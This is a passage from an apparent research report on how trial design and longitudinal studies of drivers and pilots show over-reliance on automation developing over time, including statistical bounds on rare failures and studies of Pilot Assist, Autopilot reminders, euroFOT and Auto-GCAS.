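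Using a real aircraft adds real motion, noise and physical consequences for mistakes, but it makes the emergencies less realistic. The DARWIN pilots acted out drowsiness and incapacitation. The Stanford team used its simulator for rare and cascading failures that would be too dangerous to attempt in flight. The case of most interest is a real emergency in a real aircraft, and neither setting provides it.

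Even a simulator with full absolute validity would reproduce only what a pilot does on her first flight with the assistant. Her behaviour on flight 200 also depends on what happens in between, which a single visit leaves out however realistic it is.

### Behaviour on the day of a trial

People also behave differently in a trial than at work, for reasons that have little to do with the equipment. One reason is novelty, though it isn't obvious which way novelty biases a cockpit trial. Pilots give a new assistant extra attention, which may help them catch more of its mistakes but can also distract them from flying. The novelty can also wear off almost at once, as it did for the pilots who lost patience with the language model's wordy answers.

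The pilots in these trials know that someone is watching. In the trial by Arnold and colleagues, some pilots who gave the language model a middling or good rating later explained that they had barely used it, or that they had not wanted to offend the evaluation team. Zhang and colleagues asked their pilots to think aloud, which produced much of the best evidence in the trial. But a pilot who has to explain a choice to a researcher probably considers it more carefully than one who is alone with it at the end of a long day. The pilots in the Learjet were test pilots, whose job is to look for faults in a system, so they may have questioned the assistant more than an ordinary crew would.

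Above all, pilots in a trial expect something to go wrong. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how much this matters by giving 18 airline pilots three abnormal events that appear in every round of regular training: a stall, a wind shear close to the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both as they are presented in training and in less predictable circumstances. Pilots responded correctly and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots get plenty of practice at carrying out a response but little at recognising when they need it. Smith and colleagues cite similar findings for stalls, in which pilots struggled to follow well-known procedures when surprised.

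When pilots expect something to go wrong, a trial of an assistant may overstate their average performance and understate how much it varies. An assistant that seems unnecessary in an expected engine failure might be valuable in an unexpected one. A pilot who easily overrules bad advice when she expects a trick might otherwise follow it.

Expecting a problem protects pilots only partly, though, because they still don't know what to look for. The pilots at Telluride knew in advance that their scenarios came from real accidents, and all eleven without LISA still missed the weak engine. The pilots in the FOCUS trial knew that they were testing a startle assistant, yet after the lightning strike they rated their startle at 7 out of 10 on average.

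Trials also present faults far more often than service does. The pilots in the diversion trial had made a median of 1.5 diversions in their careers, but in the trial they made three diversion decisions in 90 minutes. A pilot who faces an incident every half hour, with questionable advice from the assistant in some of them, has good reason to check everything. In airline service, where months may pass between incidents, the same pilot has much less reason to check. This suggests that short trials overestimate how much pilots check, and that it is worrying that six of eight pilots accepted Hanover despite all the encouragement to think for themselves.

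Over-reliance could instead decrease over time. Pilots who used the diversion assistant for a year might well find out that it ignores traffic, and allow for it. The first session would then show over-reliance at its worst. Whether they find out depends on how often the omission has visible consequences and on whether pilots share their experiences, and researchers can't observe either in a single visit.

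### Sixty-three flights without a failure

A trial with few runs can miss rare failures. In a trial like AIR-DA's, 21 pilots each fly three assisted runs, for a total of 63. Even if, hypothetically, no pilot made a dangerous error in any of them, the true rate of such errors could still be above zero.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

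(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With n = 63, the approximate bound is 3/63, or 4.8%, and the exact equation gives 4.6%. A perfect record over 63 flights is compatible with nearly one dangerous error in every 21 flights. At that rate, an airline with 500 flights a day would have more than twenty dangerous errors a day. The approximation is inaccurate for very small trials, but the exact equation still works. With it, four flights without a failure exclude only failure rates above 53%.

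Even 4.8% is too optimistic, because the 63 runs are not independent. A pilot who has misunderstood a display will probably misread it on all three flights, and one who has understood it will probably read it correctly each time. If 10% of pilots have such a misunderstanding and always fail, while the rest never do, the average failure rate is 10%. With 63 independent runs at that rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.9^63, about 0.1%. But with 21 pilots flying three times each, there will be no failures whenever none of the pilots has the misunderstanding. The chance of that is 0.9^21, about 11%, the same as if each pilot had flown only once.

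Real pilots lie somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this, in which the effective number of runs is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per pilot, and ρ measures how similar one pilot's outcomes are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different pilots) to 1 (always the same).

| Similarity ρ | Effective runs | Upper bound (3/n_eff) |
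|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 45 | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 31.5 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 21 | 14.3% |

If no run in a trial fails, the evaluator cannot tell which row applies, because estimating ρ requires variation in the outcomes. The evaluator has to assume a value or take one from another study, and the cautious choice is to count pilots instead of runs.

The situations also repeat. The 63 runs cover only three situations, with 21 runs each, so the bound for each situation is about 14%, even if the pilots are independent. The trial gives no bound for situations the researchers did not think of. The flap error at Telluride depended on a specific aircraft in thin air, so a trial at sea level could have run for a long time without producing it.

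Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 flights would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. If 21 pilots shared them, each would fly more than 1,400 runs and would stop being a first-time user long before the last one. Recruiting 30,000 pilots for one run each would avoid this, but the bound would then apply only to a pilot's first flight with the assistant.

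## Drivers followed over repeated drives

Researchers who study driving have followed the same people using the same system over several sessions, weeks or months, which fills part of the gap left by single-visit trials.

Most of these systems are conventional automation. Adaptive cruise control manages only speed and the distance to the car ahead. Lane-keeping assistance steers a drifting car back into its lane, while lane centring steers continuously. Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is also partial automation, although it uses machine learning to interpret camera images.

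Supervising an AI assistant should be similar to supervising a partially automated car. A driver, a pilot with an advisory system and an office worker with a language model are all responsible for work that the system usually does well, and all have something else they could be doing. The speed of learning may differ, though. A driver sees within seconds, many times an hour, whether the car has braked or held its lane, while someone who accepts a false statement from a language model may never find out. Drivers' learning times therefore probably underestimate how long people take to learn about assistants whose mistakes stay hidden.

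### Four sessions in a simulator

The Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) tested whether drivers get worse at handling emergencies as they get used to assistance. Forty-eight people each drove an 18.5-mile loop in a simulator four times over about two weeks. One group had no assistance, one had lane keeping, one had a form of adaptive cruise control, and one had both systems.

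On every drive, participants passed deer standing by the road and men loading a barrel onto a truck. In the first session, either a deer ran out or the barrel rolled across the road, and in the fourth session each driver faced the other event. The researchers timed both events so that a driver who neither slowed nor swerved would hit the obstacle.

Earlier experiments, mostly with people new to the systems, had found that assisted drivers responded poorly to emergencies. If that was because they had come to lean on the assistance, crashes should increase by the fourth session. If they did not yet understand the system, crashes should decrease. The percentages that the researchers report correspond to twelve drivers in each group:

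| Assistance | Crashed in session 1 | Crashed in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Lane keeping | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Cruise control | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Both | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. In the group with both systems, four drivers crashed in the first session and avoided the obstacle in the fourth, and nobody did the reverse. An exact test for paired outcomes gives p = 2 × 0.5^4 = 0.125, so even the largest change in the table could be chance. The emergencies were also so hard that over 80% of encounters ended in a collision, which left little room for complacency to show up as extra crashes. Drivers without assistance improved as much as those with cruise control, so drivers may simply have learned to expect an emergency.

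The researchers conclude that adaptation did not impair responses to emergencies, but their data are also compatible with a sizeable impairment or a sizeable improvement.

The eye-tracking results showed that all four groups spent about the same share of time looking through the windscreen in the first session. In the third and fourth sessions, drivers with cruise control looked at the road significantly more than drivers without assistance, apparently because they no longer had to check their speed so often. A trial with only one session would have missed this benefit of adaptation.

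People also learn to operate more capable systems quickly. Forster and colleagues studied repeated use of automated driving, which does more of the driving than any of the systems above. According to Mbelekani and Yang, in a 2019 study with five blocks of use, drivers' behaviour stabilised after the second block. In a 2020 follow-up using questionnaires, most drivers did not have a stable understanding of the system until about the fifth use. People may therefore be able to operate a system smoothly before they understand what it does.

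### Five drives or 2,800 kilometres

Two road studies of adaptive cruise control found very different learning times. In a month-long study from 2001, Weinberger and colleagues asked drivers about their experience and measured how close they came to collisions. According to Mbelekani and Yang, most drivers said they had become comfortable with the system after about two weeks or 2,800 km, and the measurements suggested that they could use it safely from then on.

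In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers with no experience of adaptive cruise control (ACC) read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance all followed the power law of learning. They levelled off after the fifth drive (185 km or 3.5 hours) and did not decline afterwards.

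The distances differ by a factor of 15. Ten drives on that route total about 370 km, so the study by Beggiato and colleagues ended at roughly an eighth of the distance at which Weinberger's drivers reported feeling comfortable. The route probably explains some of this. A driver who repeats one road soon learns how the system handles each bend and junction, whereas people in everyday traffic keep encountering rain, roadworks and unfamiliar motorways. The studies also measured different things, and someone can understand a system and have a stable level of trust in it without yet feeling comfortable. An evaluator who wants to predict when people will get used to a new assistant therefore needs to know how varied their work is as well as how many hours they have used it.

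A stable mental model can still be wrong. Beggiato and colleagues found that limitations drivers had read about but never experienced tended to disappear from their mental models. So after ten smooth drives, a driver may know less about when the system fails than she did right after reading the manual. The researchers recommend reminding users of the limitations from time to time.

This matters for any trial that begins with a briefing, because such a trial tests people when they remember the warnings best. The pilots who accepted Hanover as their diversion airport had learned earlier in the same visit that the assistant used only the data in its table. Even fewer pilots might think of the missing traffic data after two months in which it had made no difference.

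### Four weeks in a borrowed Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by US insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and filmed what they did with their hands and eyes, which questionnaires about trust do not show. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten people who drove a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that Volvo designed for drivers who keep at least one hand on the wheel.

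The longer drivers used Pilot Assist, the more often they let go of the wheel or handled a phone relative to when they drove manually. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when driving manually.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, applied the same method to three groups. Group A is the original ten drivers, reanalysed with some activities classified differently. Only groups B (ten drivers) and C (nine) are new. Every driver had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as if it were their own. Analysts coded the video of driving on motorways and similar roads at more than 25 mph, noting when a driver had both hands off the wheel and when the driver was doing something else that needed hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming, or using a phone or the car's controls.

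The researchers used odds ratios to compare weeks 1 and 2 with weeks 3 and 4. The odds of an activity are the share of time drivers spend on it divided by the remaining share, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no change. With Pilot Assist on, group A spent 5.7% of the time on other activities in the first two weeks and 18.8% in the next two. The odds rose from 0.06 to 0.23, a ratio of about 3.8. The researchers' statistical model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same driver, gives a ratio of 3.28. The table shows their estimates with 95% intervals.

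| Comparison | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other activities with Pilot Assist, second fortnight against first | 3.28 (0.96–11.2) | 4.37 (1.20–15.8) | 0.91 (0.69–1.21) |
| Both hands off with Pilot Assist, second fortnight against first | 9.55 (2.73–33.4) | Too rare to estimate | 1.16 (0.26–5.14) |
| Other activities, Pilot Assist against manual, first fortnight | 0.51 (0.17–1.51) | 0.66 (0.26–1.70) | 2.25 (1.10–4.58) |
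| Other activities, Pilot Assist against manual, second fortnight | 1.21 (0.84–1.76) | 3.32 (2.03–5.45) | 1.34 (0.69–2.59) |
| Other activities in manual driving, second fortnight against first | 1.39 (1.04–1.85) | 0.87 (0.59–1.30) | 1.53 (1.26–1.86) |

Drivers in Group B also did other activities more often over time, as in the first trial, but the kinds of activity differed. They almost never let go of the wheel. In the second fortnight they used electronics less than in the first (odds ratio 0.40, interval 0.29–0.56), but ate, groomed and did similar tasks more (odds ratio 23.7, interval 7.18–78.0). The worrying rise in phone handling seen in the first trial did not recur in either new group.

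Group C's drivers were distracted from the start, so the group did not show the same increase. With Pilot Assist on, they spent 32% of their time on other activities in the first fortnight and 34% in the second. They also let go of the wheel far more often than in manual driving, with odds ratios of 11.3 (5.52–23.2) in the first fortnight and 8.44 (2.55–27.0) in the second. A single-visit trial might have detected much of this group's disengagement, but its results for groups A and B would probably have made the system look safe.

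Several things besides the drivers had changed by the time group C took part. Volvo dealers had updated the software twice. After the first update, the car kept steering on stretches where the steering used to cut out. The second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. This may be why group C's hands-off spells with Pilot Assist lasted about 4 seconds in the second fortnight, compared with 11 seconds in group A. The trainers had also begun to stress the system's benefits instead of its limits, and the recruiters to select people by weekly motorway mileage. Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these changes. The published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that group C adapted sooner because it drove so much on the kind of road where the system works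 well.

The hours of use support that suggestion. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* quotes the lead researcher as saying that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist. In the 2024 analysis, however, the coded video of group A contains only 2.6 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, an average of about 16 minutes for each of the ten drivers.

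| Pilot Assist in the coded video | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fortnight, all drivers | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 18.0 hours |
| Second fortnight, all drivers | 1.0 hour | 0.6 hours | 7.9 hours |
| Average per driver over four weeks | 16 minutes | 18 minutes | 2.9 hours |

The drivers had somewhat more experience than the analysis counted, because the analysts excluded slower roads and dark or blurred video. Even so, the average driver in group C used Pilot Assist for about two hours in the first two weeks, several times as long as a driver in group A or B did in four weeks. Group C may have gone through the same change within its first few days, which a comparison of two-week periods cannot show. A trip-by-trip analysis of that group's first two weeks could test this.

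The small amount of driving also makes some of the estimates fragile. Group B's 24-fold increase in eating, grooming and similar tasks is based on about 36 minutes of driving with Pilot Assist in the second fortnight, during which ten people spent less than nine minutes on such tasks. One driver's behavior on a single trip could therefore change the figure considerably.

Not all of the increase is due to automation. Groups A and C also did more of these things while driving manually in the second fortnight. They may have got used to the car or forgotten about the cameras. Group C's manual driving got worse but its driving with Pilot Assist stayed the same, so the gap between the two narrowed.

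The evidence on adaptive cruise control alone is mixed. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior change over time when driving with adaptive cruise control*, followed ten drivers for four weeks. A combined measure of hands-off driving and electronics use increased more with cruise control than in manual driving, but phone handling and hands-off driving, taken separately, increased only in manual driving.

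### Learning the timing of the reminders

Many cars now monitor whether the driver is holding the wheel or watching the road, and remind her if she isn't. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people adapt to these reminders. They gave 14 drivers with no experience of partial automation a Tesla Model 3 for a month. When the sensors in the steering wheel detect no turning force, Autopilot first shows a silent message on the screen. If the driver does not respond, it adds sounds, and finally slows the car and locks her out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

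The researchers counted 3,858 sequences of reminders over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, and 98% of them ended at the silent message. They estimated weekly rates per 1,000 miles, so the results do not depend on how much people drove.

| Week | Silent reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Ratio to week 1 | Escalated reminders, per 1,000 miles | Ratio to week 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | – | 4.2 | – |
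| 2 | 284 | 1.08 (0.98–1.19) | 2.5 | 0.59 (0.33–1.06) |
| 3 | 328 | 1.25 (1.13–1.38) | 2.1 | 0.51 (0.22–1.17) |
| 4 | 331 | 1.26 (1.15–1.38) | 1.5 | 0.36 (0.17–0.77) |

Drivers triggered more reminders as the month went on but let fewer of them escalate. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before a reminder escalated. In the seconds around a silent reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1 (interval 30–36), and the share of time spent looking away from both the road and the screen was 9 points higher (7–11). After a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner.

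The reminders prevented the longest lapses. There were nine lockouts in week 1 and one in week 4, although one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16. Drivers learned to satisfy the sensor, which only partly overlaps with watching the road. In 3% of cases, they stopped the reminder by moving the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. Similarly, if an AI assistant asks users to confirm that they have checked its output, they may get faster at confirming without checking any more carefully.

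Unlike the Volvo trials, this study has data from four points in time, which show two speeds of learning. The average silent reminder shortened from 3.45 to 3.00 seconds after the first week, then stayed about the same. The number of silent reminders kept rising until week 3 and barely changed in week 4. That might be a plateau, but Mueller and colleagues say they cannot tell whether behaviour had stabilised. They also examined only the seconds around each reminder, which show little about how attentive drivers were during the rest of a trip.

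Surveys of people who own such cars suggest that disengagement continues after the first month. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) cites earlier research in which drivers who had become familiar with partial automation often used it to help them do other things. The paper's own survey found that regular users do such things more often and for longer with the system on, because they believe it is safer than doing them while driving manually. Many find reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse, which fits the behaviour of the 14 Tesla drivers. A survey at one point in time cannot show whether these habits took weeks or years to develop, or whether people who like to multitask are more likely to use the system.

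### A year with adaptive cruise control

Few studies have lasted long enough to cover that later period. *Behavioral changes and user acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, by Benmimoun, Zlocki and Eckstein, describes one that did, which was part of a large European field trial called euroFOT. The researchers put data loggers in 100 newly bought cars with adaptive cruise control and a collision warning. Both systems were off for the first three months to provide a baseline. For the next nine months, the owners could use them as they wished.

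By the last months of the trial, drivers had cruise control on for 31% more travel time than in the first months and activated it 53% more often. Yet in questionnaires they reported no change in how they used the system, and their trust ratings stayed flat.

The increase may be partly seasonal, because the first and last months fell at different times of year and people make more long motorway trips in some seasons. The drivers had also chosen to buy the system, so they were probably keener on it than most. Still, the trial covered far more people than the Volvo and Tesla studies and lasted nine months rather than one. Reliance was higher at the end than at the beginning, long after the two weeks Weinberger's drivers took to become comfortable.

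### Attention and understanding on different clocks

The table puts the measured times side by side.

| What researchers measured | When it stabilised | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Operating an automated driving system | After the second block of use | Forster and colleagues, 2019 |
| Understanding an automated driving system | By about the fifth use | Forster and colleagues, 2020 |
| Trust in adaptive cruise control and learning to use it | After five drives, or 3.5 hours | Beggiato and colleagues |
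| Feeling comfortable with adaptive cruise control | About two weeks, or 2,800 km | Weinberger and colleagues |
| Responding to Autopilot's silent reminders | After the first week | Mueller and colleagues |
| Frequency of those reminders | Possibly by week 3 | Mueller and colleagues |
| Other activities with Pilot Assist | Before week 3 in group C, unknown in groups A and B | Reagan and colleagues |
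| Time with adaptive cruise control on | Unknown, higher after nine months than at first | Benmimoun and colleagues |

Trust and understanding seem to settle within a few drives, while disengagement was still growing in the second fortnight for groups A and B. But group A's disengagement grew within about 16 minutes of recorded use per driver, whereas trust took 3.5 hours to settle in the study by Beggiato and colleagues. Even if the Volvo drivers used Pilot Assist for several times as long as the coded video shows, their attention had started to shift well before 3.5 hours. The Volvo data therefore don't support the conclusion that inattention develops slowly and continues long after learning has finished. With only two measurements, we can't tell whether attention levelled off soon after the trial ended or continued to fall for a year.

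The comparison is also between different systems. The early plateaus in trust come mostly from studies of adaptive cruise control, while the clearest growth in disengagement comes from studies of partial automation, which also handles the steering. Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, which keeps their hands busy and their eyes on the lane. A proper test would measure trust, understanding and distraction in the same people on every drive with partial automation, and no study here did that.

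The samples were also small. The interval for group A's overall increase runs from 0.96 to 11.2, so it includes both no change and an elevenfold rise in the odds. Most participants in the Volvo trials were well-educated commuters around Boston, and 12 of the 14 Tesla drivers were men. Participants had volunteered to drive a borrowed car fitted with cameras, which could have made them more careful than owners, especially at first. If that caution wore off, part of the measured adaptation came from drivers getting used to being studied.

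Researchers who measured mental effort instead of visible behaviour got different results. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), a US research charity, and the University of Utah trained 30 people on one of five cars with partial automation, tested them on two stretches of motorway, and let them commute in the cars for six to eight weeks. According to Reagan and colleagues, new users had a similar workload with and without automation. After about six weeks of practice, their workload was higher with automation than in manual driving. It had fallen since the first test only on the simpler motorway. Practised drivers may therefore have been making an effort to supervise the car on the more demanding road. That is hard to reconcile with group C's habits, though drivers on a test route with sensors attached are unlikely to do things like eat at the wheel.

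The mismatch in the euroFOT data is harder to explain away, because the same people gave steady ratings of trust while using the same system more and more. This makes sense if trust and reliance are separate, as Lee and See argued. A driver can decide within a week how much she trusts cruise control, then spend months finding new occasions to use it, such as heavier traffic or shorter trips. Her exposure to the system's failures can grow even if her opinion of it stays the same. An evaluator who ends a trial when trust ratings level off may therefore miss later increases in reliance.

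### Simulator and road compared

Few studies measured the same behaviour both in a simulator and on the road. In those that did, the simulator and road results agreed more closely on attitudes than on attention.

The Federal Highway Administration and Benmimoun and colleagues both used the Van der Laan acceptance scale, which measures how useful and satisfying drivers find a system. Ratings barely changed over four simulator sessions or over a year on the road. The simulator researchers interpret their result as stable trust, but satisfaction is not the same as trust. Most of their drivers also filled in the second questionnaire just after a crash, which could have cancelled out an earlier increase in ratings. Ratings did not rise on the road either, where there was no such crash, so acceptance probably was stable in both studies. Drivers' understanding settled at about the fifth use both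 in Forster's work on automated driving and in Beggiato's on-road study, though the systems were different.

In the simulator, drivers with cruise control looked at the road more as they gained experience. In the Teslas, drivers looked away more, at least in the seconds around a reminder. This is partly because Autopilot also steers, but motivation probably matters too. Someone on a half-hour drive in a laboratory has few messages to answer and a researcher nearby, so when automation frees some of her attention, the road is the most interesting thing left to look at. On a daily commute, more things compete with the road for a driver's attention. A simulator may therefore be a good way to measure how much attention an assistant frees, but a poor way to learn what people do with it.

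The Federal Highway Administration team had worried about the opposite bias, that people in a simulator might test a system's limits more freely than on a real road, which would exaggerate the harm from automation. That could well be true in the first session, but once a system has become routine, the simulator's lack of distractions may matter more.

There is no matching road measurement for emergencies, because researchers cannot stage them in front of commuters. Crash records are the nearest substitute, but they contain few events. The 100 cars in euroFOT had fewer than four accidents. *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions*, a study for the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. It found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and whether the automation was on, and it describes drivers as actively supervising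 the system.

This result counts against the more alarming readings of the Volvo and Tesla trials, but it does not contradict them. Automation can make driving safer in ways that offset some inattention. With cruise control on, gaps of less than half a second to the car ahead were 73% less common on motorways in the euroFOT cars, and harsh braking was 67% less common. A driver who eats breakfast while the car keeps a larger gap may be no more likely to crash than one who follows closely with both hands on the wheel, as long as the system detects every obstacle in the road.

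## Pilots followed in airline and military service

Airlines and air forces train, observe and record their pilots more closely than car owners would accept, which makes aviation a good place to study how people adapt to conventional automation over years. There is almost no evidence on how pilots adapt to machine-learned assistants, and no published study appears to have followed airline crews through months of ordinary flights with one.

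The closest record with newer technology comes from test flights rather than ordinary service. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flights between 2021 and 2023 to track the rise and fall of trust in an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot on board. Three of the five authors work for Ribbit, which develops such aircraft.

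Airlines use AI mostly on the ground. *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry* (Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok, 2026) describes how Turkish Airlines uses it for dispatch, crew rosters, maintenance and safety analysis. Staff said in interviews that the tools make work more efficient but that interpreting and checking the output takes effort. The study did not follow them over time, so it is unclear whether that effort lasts.

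Earlier automation is therefore the best available substitute. Unlike many AI assistants, it follows rules that seldom change, so what a pilot learned about it last year is usually still true.

### Moving to the Boeing 757

The Boeing 757 was the first highly automated airliner that many US pilots flew. Its flight management computer can guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until after landing. Pilots call its cockpit a "glass cockpit" because screens replace some of the traditional dials.

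Earl Wiener of the University of Miami studied 757 crews at two US airlines over three years for NASA. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (1989) reports that pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage a flight. His later summary, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, reports that high-technology cockpits require less physical work but more planning and monitoring, and that many pilots worried about becoming complacent.

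Wiener then followed pilots at Continental Airlines, which had no glass cockpits before 1994. For *Transition to Glass*, Wiener, Chute and Moses (1999) gave questionnaires to Boeing 757 pilots on the first day of training, three to four months after training, and after 12 to 14 months of line flying. They also interviewed pilots and instructors, attended ground school and watched crews from the cockpit's spare seat. Pilots generally had high morale and viewed the automation positively, but they worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look outside.

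Wiener and colleagues reprint an anonymous incident report, probably from another airline, that illustrates the second concern. A pilot new to his aircraft had clearance to descend to 24,000 feet but entered 10,000 by mistake. He and the pilot training him then looked down to program the computer. They were passing 22,000 feet when the controller asked for their altitude.

People had raised these problems well before the studies. Wiener and colleagues recount that two reports to the US Congress, in 1977 and 1980, named automation as a safety problem for the coming decade, and that early critics asked whether pilots would make large errors, lose track of the aircraft or lose manual skill. But nobody had the measurements to estimate how often these things would happen.

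The Continental study has two weaknesses that matter for measuring adaptation. First, of the 147 pilots with usable first questionnaires, only 99 completed all three. Some pilots had left the 757 because of its schedules, so the missing third may have held different opinions. If, for example, 80 of the 99 had said at the end that they were comfortable with the automation, the share among all 147 could be anywhere from 54% to 87%, depending on the views of the 48 who dropped out. Second, Continental was recovering from bankruptcy, and morale rose throughout the airline during the study. Pilots' opinions of the cockpit might have improved over the year simply because they felt better about the company.

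In 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward gave 15 of Wiener's original attitude statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large airline. The 562 pilots who gave usable answers had flown these aircraft for an average of five years. In *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* (1999), they report that the answers closely matched those from Wiener's first study a decade earlier, although the median pilot had 2,570 hours on the aircraft, compared with 1,100 in the earlier study. Pilots with more experience of automation felt somewhat more comfortable with it.

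This could mean that attitudes settle early, but the comparison cannot show whether they settled in the first week or the second year, because 1,100 hours is about two years of flying at the 530 hours a year these pilots averaged. The correlation with experience is also ambiguous, since pilots who disliked automation may have moved to other aircraft. Only a fifth of the pilots who received the survey returned it.

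The most useful result may come from a statement that Hutchins and colleagues added themselves, that the pilot always consults the flight mode annunciator, a display that shows what the autopilot is currently doing. Several pilots answered that they did not, and wrote in the margin that they knew they should. Attitudes can evidently stay positive and stable while pilots become less diligent about checking, a mismatch similar to the one in the euroFOT trial. It is still unclear how closely pilots' trust ratings match their use of automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026) recently studied this question with 17 military aviators in a simulated flying task.

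### Fighter pilots and automatic ground avoidance

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, in September 2014. It is conventional automation that compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

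Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,670, or about 0.18%. The Air Force couldn't use that figure to predict whether squadrons would leave the system switched on, because it describes only the recovery manoeuvre.

Lyons (2015), a study of the test pilots, engineers and managers, described operational pilots' acceptance of the system as "largely unknown". It listed rumours, misuse, disuse and habits carried over from earlier systems among the concerns. Lyons and his colleagues then surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots in three rounds from 2015 to 2018, which Lyons (2021) summarises in *Trust Research in AFRL*.

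| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS, and early errors made them uncertain. Some units flew with it off, and others turned it off for formation flights. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, analysed interviews from that year and found that pilots tended to blame faults on hardware and kept a healthy scepticism. The researchers were surprised that activations had not damaged the system's reputation.

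By the second year, stories of pilots saved by the system had spread through the squadrons. In the one Lyons calls the tipping point, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn and was, by Shapiro's account, less than four seconds from the ground when the aircraft recovered itself. A video of the event circulated. Pilots were also triggering the recovery manoeuvre themselves in training to practise it. Meanwhile, a new kind of nuisance activation was causing growing concern, and engineers had a fix on the way by the third year. A study that stopped after twelve months would have recorded lukewarm trust and missed both its recovery and the new fault.

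Before Auto-GCAS takes over, two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other. They tell the pilot that an activation is near, but pilots can also use them to gauge how much room is left. Ho and colleagues did not expect to find that this cue could change how pilots fly on operations, although the chevrons were already on Lyons's list of concerns from the test community. By the third year, the Air Force had built the chevrons into training and operations for strafing, in which pilots dive at targets on the ground. Lyons presents this as a sign of acceptance but gives no figures on whether pilots flew lower as a result, so the change is hard to judge.

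The activation rates might have settled that question if Lyons had defined them. If they are the share of pilots who had ever experienced an activation, they should rise even if nobody flew differently. With a constant 10% chance each year, the share after t years is 1 − 0.9^t, which gives 10%, 19% and 27% after one, two and three years. The reported 34% is higher, but the difference is within the margin of error of about ten percentage points for samples of this size. If the rates are the share who had an activation during the past year, they more than tripled, possibly because pilots had started to fly closer to the ground, relying on the system to prevent a crash. The first reading fits Lyons's remark that direct experience was growing, but he did not publish the data needed to rule out the second.

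Auto-GCAS has done what its designers hoped. Shapiro cites an Air Force forecast that it would save 10 lives over the remaining service life of the F-16. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, already credits it with saving 13 pilots on its web page *Auto GCAS*. Some of those pilots might have pulled up or ejected in time without it, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes caused by extra risk-taking. Comparing ground collisions per flight hour before and after the system was introduced would account for both possibilities.

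### Warnings that pilots ignored

Auto-GCAS exists partly because pilots had adapted badly to earlier warning systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, engineers had put six ground-warning systems on the F-16. These often warned too early, so pilots got annoyed and ignored the warnings or switched them off. Amy Burns, who managed the Auto-GCAS programme, told the magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite these systems.

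Smith and colleagues saw pilots switch off systems after false alerts within a single simulator visit. The history of the F-16 suggests that this reaction can last for years if the false alerts continue, but it is weak evidence about individual pilots. The accident rate could have stayed the same because pilots ignored the warnings, or because they were unconscious or too disoriented to react. Burns's account may also be biased, because she was explaining why the Air Force needed her programme.

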